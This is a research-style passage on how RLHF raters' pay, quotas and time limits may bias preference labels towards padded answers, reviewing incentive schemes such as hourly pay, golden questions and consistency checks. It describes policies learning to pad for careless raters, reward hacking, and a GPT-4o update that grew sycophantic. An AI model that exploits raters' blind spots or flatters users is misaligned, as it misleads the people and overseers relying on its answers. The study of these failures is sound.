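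A chatbot can pick up information about a user from the conversation, but a policy in ordinary RLHF usually has no information about who will rate its answer. If it could single out careless raters, a few of them could do a lot of damage. Suppose 2% of labels come from skimmers who pick the padded answer 80% of the time, and everyone else splits evenly. If the vendor spreads those labels over all prompts, the padded answer wins 50.6% of the time, and the policy gains almost nothing from padding. But if the skimmers do all the rating on one recognisable subject, the padded answer wins 80% of the time there, and the policy can learn to pad its answers on that subject alone.

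The way a vendor assigns work could therefore concentrate skimming in certain kinds of tasks. Raters might skim medical questions more if one badly paid project handled all of them, or long answers more if a single time limit was too short only for those. The link would be most like the one in the simulation if contributors both wrote the prompts and rated the replies, because the prompt could then reveal something about the rater.

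OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that user approval can mislead the developer of a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more flattering and inclined to agree with users, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this might have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

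Piece rates can't explain this case, since the users weren't paid to rate replies to their own messages. OpenAI didn't say whose judgments went into the main reward, but if paid raters contributed, they may have been less susceptible to flattery than the users were. Chandna and colleagues likewise warn against treating user and annotator feedback as equivalent. The episode supports the last step of the argument, that raters' approval changes the model, but not the first, that pay leads to careless reading.

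### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied raters' pay and then trained a policy on the results, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The 2019 and 2020 projects differed in too many other ways, and Wen and colleagues used one pay scheme and one time limit for each task. The only direct replication of their work that appears to be public uses Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so it is also unclear to what extent stronger models would exploit hurried raters.

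The experiment could extend the earlier proposal to randomly assign raters to a piece rate or an hourly wage. The researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's choices and a policy on each reward model, keeping everything else the same. People outside both groups, with no time limit and full access to sources, would judge the policies' answers for accuracy and padding.

A small difference between raters could become easy to see in the policies trained on their choices. Suppose the piece-rate group picks a padded answer 60% of the time and the hourly group 55%. If 10% of the starting model's answers are padded and the penalty weight is 0.1, then by the amplification formula, training would raise that share to 87% for the piece-rate policy and 45% for the hourly policy. Real training would probably reach neither figure.

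One policy per group wouldn't be enough, because training runs vary a lot. In the 2019 study, a Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000, which Ziegler and colleagues attribute largely to noise. They also found that runs with the same penalty weight could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted the weight during training until each run reached a chosen distance. A pay experiment would need the same adjustment, or one policy might look more padded only because it had moved further from the starting model.

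The researchers would also have to decide whether to give each group the same number of labels or the same budget. At the rates used earlier, a five-minute comparison on a piece rate costs $1.25, and a ten-minute comparison at $15 an hour costs $2.50, so $60,000 would buy 48,000 piece-rate comparisons or 24,000 hourly ones. Using the same number of labels would isolate the effect of pay on the quality of each label, while using the same budget would show which pay scheme gives a developer better results for the money.

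Halving the number of labels might reduce a reward model's accuracy less than expected. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling their data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. If that held here, the slower group's labels would have to make up a gap of about one point. But overall accuracy could fail to reflect the most important difference, because two reward models can predict the same number of choices correctly while only one of them rewards padding.

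## Changing pay and pace to make raters harder to exploit

Most reforms to raters' pay and pace either reduce what raters lose by taking the time to read or reduce what they gain by relying on surface cues. No such reform stops training from amplifying any bias that raters still share.

### Hourly pay without quotas

If pay and speed targets make raters read less, one remedy is to pay them by the hour with no quota. This removes the financial reward for skimming, though raters can still skim and idle. It doesn't address a preference for long answers that people have even when they aren't rushed. Volunteers on public comparison sites seem to have this preference.

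Vendors who worry about idling could reward speed only after checking quality. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on office work, used such a scheme to measure how long people take to do the same tasks. Two annotators did each task, and an expert sent back any file that fell short until it passed. Annotators earned daily scores that favoured efficient work, and the top quarter of those who met the quality standard received 1.5 times the base daily pay. If both annotators on a task had to revise their work, neither earned any points for it.

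This works better for spreadsheets than for preference ratings, because an expert can see errors in a spreadsheet but can check a rater's choice only by comparing the two answers again.

### Time allowances that grow with the answers

A vendor that wants to keep a timer could set it by the amount of work. For example, it could allow one minute for the prompt and verdict, one minute for every 250 words, and 30 seconds for each factual claim. Two 100-word answers with two claims each would get 3.8 minutes, and two 500-word answers with ten claims each would get 15 minutes. This also gives raters time to read, and it helps most with the long comparisons that a uniform five-minute limit cuts short.

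Giving raters a longer time allowance for longer comparisons can backfire if the vendor pays for the whole allowance however quickly the rater finishes. At 25 cents a minute, a comparison with a 15-minute allowance pays $3.75, so a rater who skims it in four minutes earns $56.25 an hour. A shorter comparison with a 3.8-minute allowance pays 95 cents, so skimming it in two minutes earns $28.50 an hour. Skimmers would then seek out the long comparisons, which are the ones developers most need someone to read. Paying only for the minutes a rater uses, up to the allowance, removes that incentive, though it lets raters idle on paid time.

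Generous time limits need not make work slow. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied Mechanical Turk workers in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. The workers had two and a half hours for image-description tasks that took about four minutes. They earned a fixed sum per task, so they had no reason to linger, and they got faster with practice while their accuracy barely changed. The study had no group with a tight limit, so it can't show that the generous limit improved their work.

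### Bonuses when the company sees only a sample

Unlike an hourly wage, an accuracy bonus gives raters a reason to read, but a company can afford to check only some of their work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with a rater who privately decides what share of comparisons to judge carefully and picks at random on the rest. The company inspects n of the ratings and pays according to what it finds.

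The bonus can be all-or-nothing, paid in full to raters who reach a pass mark, or it can rise steadily with measured quality. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company observes the rater's care directly. For a sample of n ratings, the company's loss relative to that ideal is proportional to 1/√(n log n) under the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n under the rising one. Raising the sample from 100 ratings to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% under the all-or-nothing bonus and 75% under the rising one.

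The loss arises because a careful rater can have an unlucky sample, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that chance. A larger sample reduces the role of luck, but if there is a pass mark, raters can respond by reducing their effort until they are just above it, where luck matters again.

These formulas describe how quickly the loss shrinks, not how large it is, so a pass mark could still do better with a small sample. A pass mark also gives the company clearer control over how much effort a rater chooses. If raters cared only about their average pay, a rising bonus would cause no loss, even with a single inspected rating, but people who pay their rent from rating work seem unlikely to care only about the average. Liu and colleagues support the theory with simulations but did not try the two bonuses on real raters. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants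 in studies of human–AI decisions, warns that large bonuses may not produce better work and recommends testing them in a pilot.

### Asking the same question twice

A company has to measure quality before it can pay for it. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect at least 100 to 500 of a rater's judgments to assess that rater reasonably well. Most pairs in those datasets are close calls, on which careful people also disagree. For a rater who completes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to inspect at least 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the company might do just as well to hire the expert to do the rating.

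Their alternative is to give raters some of the same pairs again and count how often they repeat their choice. If η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes their mind, then

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This avoids penalising a rater for unusual tastes and needs no expert. In simulations, it generally served the company better than expert checks, especially on ambiguous pairs.

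The check depends on careless raters choosing at random. The table applies the formula, with δ = 0.02, to raters who choose by length instead. The last column shows the share of careful judgments that a company would infer from each rater's record.

| Rater | Same choice twice | Inferred care |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on every pair | 99% | 100% |
| Careful on 80% of pairs, coin flips on the rest | 89% | 80% |
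| Coin flips on every pair | 50% | 0% |
| Picks the longer answer 80% of the time, deciding afresh each time | 68% | 37% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 102% |

A rater who always chose the longer response would pass a consistency check with a higher score than a careful rater, and a bonus that rose with consistency would pay them slightly more. A rater who followed such cues inconsistently would fail. The check could therefore leave a vendor with ratings that have less random error but more shared bias.

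A vendor could fix the check by changing the pair before repeating it. The first version could pad answer A and the second answer B, leaving the substance of both unchanged. A rater who judged the substance should usually make the same choice, while one who follows length will switch. This measures exploitability directly, but someone has to verify that the padding adds no substance.

### Questions with known answers

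Vendors can also mix in questions whose answers they already know and pay a bonus for getting them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work. If the answers aren't clear, a wrong reply may be a reasonable difference of opinion, and if the questions stand out, raters may read only those. To find suitable questions, the researchers select pairs on which an existing reward model is very confident, and they suggest that people then review the selection.

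In one experiment, 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw tests that looked like ordinary pairs, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of test | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one |
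|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking tests separated good raters from poor ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the explicit instructions. The gap shows that the tests can help identify careful raters, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn one. The tests were also easy to pass without much reading, because in both, raters could largely tell which answer was safer from the opening sentences.

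Choosing tests by a reward model's confidence may also let raters pass by picking the longer answer. If the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, it may be most confident when the better answer is also the longer one. If that were true of 90% of the tests, a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass two in a row 81% of the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a related check for unpaid users, who compare answers from two models of known unequal quality. This check has the same weakness if the better model also writes longer answers.

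Because raters rely on cues such as length and confidence, about half of the tests should include a long, confident answer that is wrong. If many more do, raters will learn to pick the shorter answer instead. Vendors also need many tests. Liu and colleagues suggest a few tens to a hundred, partly because annotators can work together to identify a small set.

The bonus needed to make careful reading worthwhile depends on the pay scheme. Suppose careful reading takes six extra minutes, the vendor tests one rating in ten, and careful raters pass 85% of tests while people who pick the longer answer pass 70%. On a piece rate, six minutes might cost the rater $1.50 in lost earnings. The bonus would have to be $100 per passed test, since 0.1 × 0.15 × $100 = $1.50. On an hourly wage, the rater loses no earnings. If the rater values the extra effort at ten cents, a bonus of $6.67 is enough. If the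 longer answer is wrong in half the tests, people who pick it pass only 50%, and the hourly rater's bonus can fall to $2.86. An accuracy bonus may therefore be too small to matter with a piece rate, while the same bonus could work with an hourly wage.

Tests help in another way when raters review an AI's choices. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a rater who approves everything also scores 95%, so paying for accuracy offers little reward for checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting "sentinel" tasks so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a fifth of the items were planted errors, a rater who approved everything would score 76%.

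### Paying raters to agree

Agreement bonuses are cheaper because they need no answer key. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that such bonuses can't guarantee that honest, careful evaluation pays best. Their proof assumes that each evaluator can get useful information by making an effort, or notice something irrelevant at a glance, such as an essay's length or formatting. Payments based only on the evaluators' reports can't depend on which of the two they are reporting. With a $1 bonus for each match, raters who are independently right 80% of the time would average 68 cents, and raters who all picked the longer answer would average $1.

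*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an earlier Mechanical Turk experiment in which participants soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. People with no financial reason to be truthful were more honest. Participants could see the possible earnings and the experiment ran for many rounds, which made coordination unusually easy. However, preference raters could coordinate without planning to if they all found length the quickest thing to judge.

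Gao and colleagues recommend checking an occasional report against a trusted evaluator's and paying a flat amount for the rest. They show that this needs fewer trusted checks than combining the checks with paying raters for agreement, under a condition met by every applicable agreement scheme they knew of. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes another remedy, which also pays careful raters for predicting what careless ones will report. If a rater picks the short answer and correctly predicts that skimmers will pick the long one, the developer learns where length misleads raters.

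### Paying raters to skip

Paying raters to skip questions is based on the claim that raters who can't judge the content fall back on cues. Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions cites a scheme by Shah and Zhou that uses known-answer questions to encourage workers to answer only when confident. For example, if a vendor gave one point for a correct answer, 0.7 for a skip and zero for a wrong answer, raters would earn the most points on average by answering only when they were more than 70% confident.

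This doesn't necessarily remove the reliance on length. In the earlier example, the longer answer is better 70% of the time, careful reading is right 85% of the time and skimming is right 60% of the time. When a skimmer's impression favours the longer answer, they are 78% confident and answer. When it favours the shorter one, they are at most 61% confident in either answer, so they skip. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but every label they submit still favours the longer answer. A careful reader is at least 71% confident on every pair and would answer them all.

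Paying raters nearly as much for a skip as for an answer also gives them an incentive to skip constantly. Vendors could cap the number of skips or pay only for the time spent deciding whether to skip. They could also send skipped pairs to specialists so that the data still covers difficult subjects.

### Paying for written reasons

Requiring raters to explain their choices could make them read the responses and give reviewers something to inspect. It affects both reading and the use of cues, provided that raters form the reason before choosing and don't merely justify the choice. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) had crowd workers judge statements about COVID-19, find a web page as evidence and explain their verdicts. In their explanations, 48% of the workers only copied text from the page and 46% used only their own words.

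Copying was not a clear sign of poor work. Workers who wrote their own explanations did slightly better on one measure, but judgments with copied explanations were error-free slightly more often. A vendor that rejected copied explanations could lose useful evidence and encourage workers to have a chatbot write original ones. Karya's workers still slightly preferred longer answers when they gave their reasons aloud.

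A more useful rule might require raters to quote the sentence that decided their choice and link to a source that confirms or contradicts it. A reviewer could check that quickly. If the extra work took raters two minutes at $30 an hour, it would add $1 to the cost of each rating. If a vendor didn't pay for that time, raters would again feel pressure to hurry.

### Fewer raters, kept longer

Keeping a smaller group of good raters mainly changes who does the reading. Hata and colleagues analysed about nine million image annotations and found that workers' accuracy hardly changed over weeks or months. Among people who completed at least 100 description tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. A worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

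They also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers that varied how good work had to be for the requester to accept it. Workers who were already above the standard didn't improve when it rose, and many below it left. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading study, by contrast, people worked harder when they feared rejection. Extra effort may help less on image tasks. For work like this, choosing raters well could matter more than motivating them.

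The stable accuracy is also some evidence against the worry that long-serving raters learn which shortcuts go undetected. But Hata and colleagues measured accuracy by other workers' majority vote, which wouldn't reveal a shortcut those workers shared. They also found that descriptions became slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 82.4% to 78.4%. Workers may have saved effort in a way the accuracy check didn't measure.

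A short entrance test can also select for the wrong thing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's team in 2022 used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers. That helps find raters who share the researchers' judgment, including any weakness for confident prose. The smaller the group of raters, the more its average preference depends on who is in it. If individual raters' preferences for length typically differ by ten percentage points, the average for a group of ten will vary by about three points from one group to the next, compared with one point for a group of 100. Collecting more labels from the same ten people doesn't reduce that variation.

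### A $10,000 budget

Slower ratings cost more, so a developer has to decide whether less bias is worth having fewer ratings. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters earn $30 an hour, ignoring the vendor's fee, and compare pairs of equally good answers, one of which is padded. Unbiased raters would choose the padded answer 50% of the time. Raters who spend five minutes on each comparison choose it 59% of the time, at $2.50 per rating, while raters who spend fifteen minutes choose it 53% of the time, at $7.50 per rating.

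| | Five-minute ratings | Fifteen-minute ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Number for $10,000 | 4,000 | 1,333 |
| Shared bias | 9 points | 3 points |
| Sampling error | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Typical total error | 9.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Padding after training, from 10% | 81% | 27% |

The sampling error is 50/√n, and the total is √(bias² + sampling error²). The last row uses the earlier amplification formula with a penalty weight of 0.1. The slower ratings are clearly better here because they remove six points of bias and add very little sampling error. This result depends on the assumed biases, and the faster ratings would be better if their bias were below about 3.2 points.

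Fast ratings are easier to justify when a developer needs to cover many subjects. With the biases in the table, they are more accurate than slow ones for budgets below about $174. If the developer divided the $10,000 among 100 subjects and estimated each one separately, the $100 for each subject would buy 40 fast ratings, with a typical error of 12 points, or 13 slow ones, with a typical error of 14. But a reward model doesn't learn each subject separately. Sampling errors in different subjects partly cancel, while a preference for padding that appears in all of them accumulates.

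More labels can also capture rare kinds of mistakes, and fresh labels let raters mark down a trick the latest policy has learned. Slower rating doesn't delay a batch if the budget is fixed, since both options in the table use about 333 hours of work. It causes a delay only if the developer still requires 4,000 labels, which would take 1,000 hours and cost $30,000 at the slower pace.

A developer could also buy both kinds of ratings, spending $7,500 on 3,000 fast labels and $2,500 on 333 slow ones. Comparing the groups on similar pairs would estimate the six-point difference in bias with a standard error of about 2.9 points, which is just small enough to detect it. The developer could then lower the reward for padding and keep the wider coverage of the fast ratings, though the three points of bias in the slow ones would remain.

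### Errors that raters can't detect

To catch an error, a rater must check for it and recognise it, and pay mostly affects whether they check. Suppose generalists recognise a subtle chemistry error 5% of the time when they check for it. Raising the share who check from 20% to 100% increases the share who catch it from 1% to 5%. A chemist who checks only half the time but recognises the error in 80% of those checks would catch it 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for accuracy, but the evaluators still mistook wrong programs for correct ones more often after the model was trained.

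When raters lack the knowledge to spot an error, an accuracy bonus can increase their reliance on cues such as length. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a rater who can't follow the chemistry in two answers will earn the bonus most often by choosing the longer one. Such comparisons need a specialist, a reliable source or a program that can test the answer.
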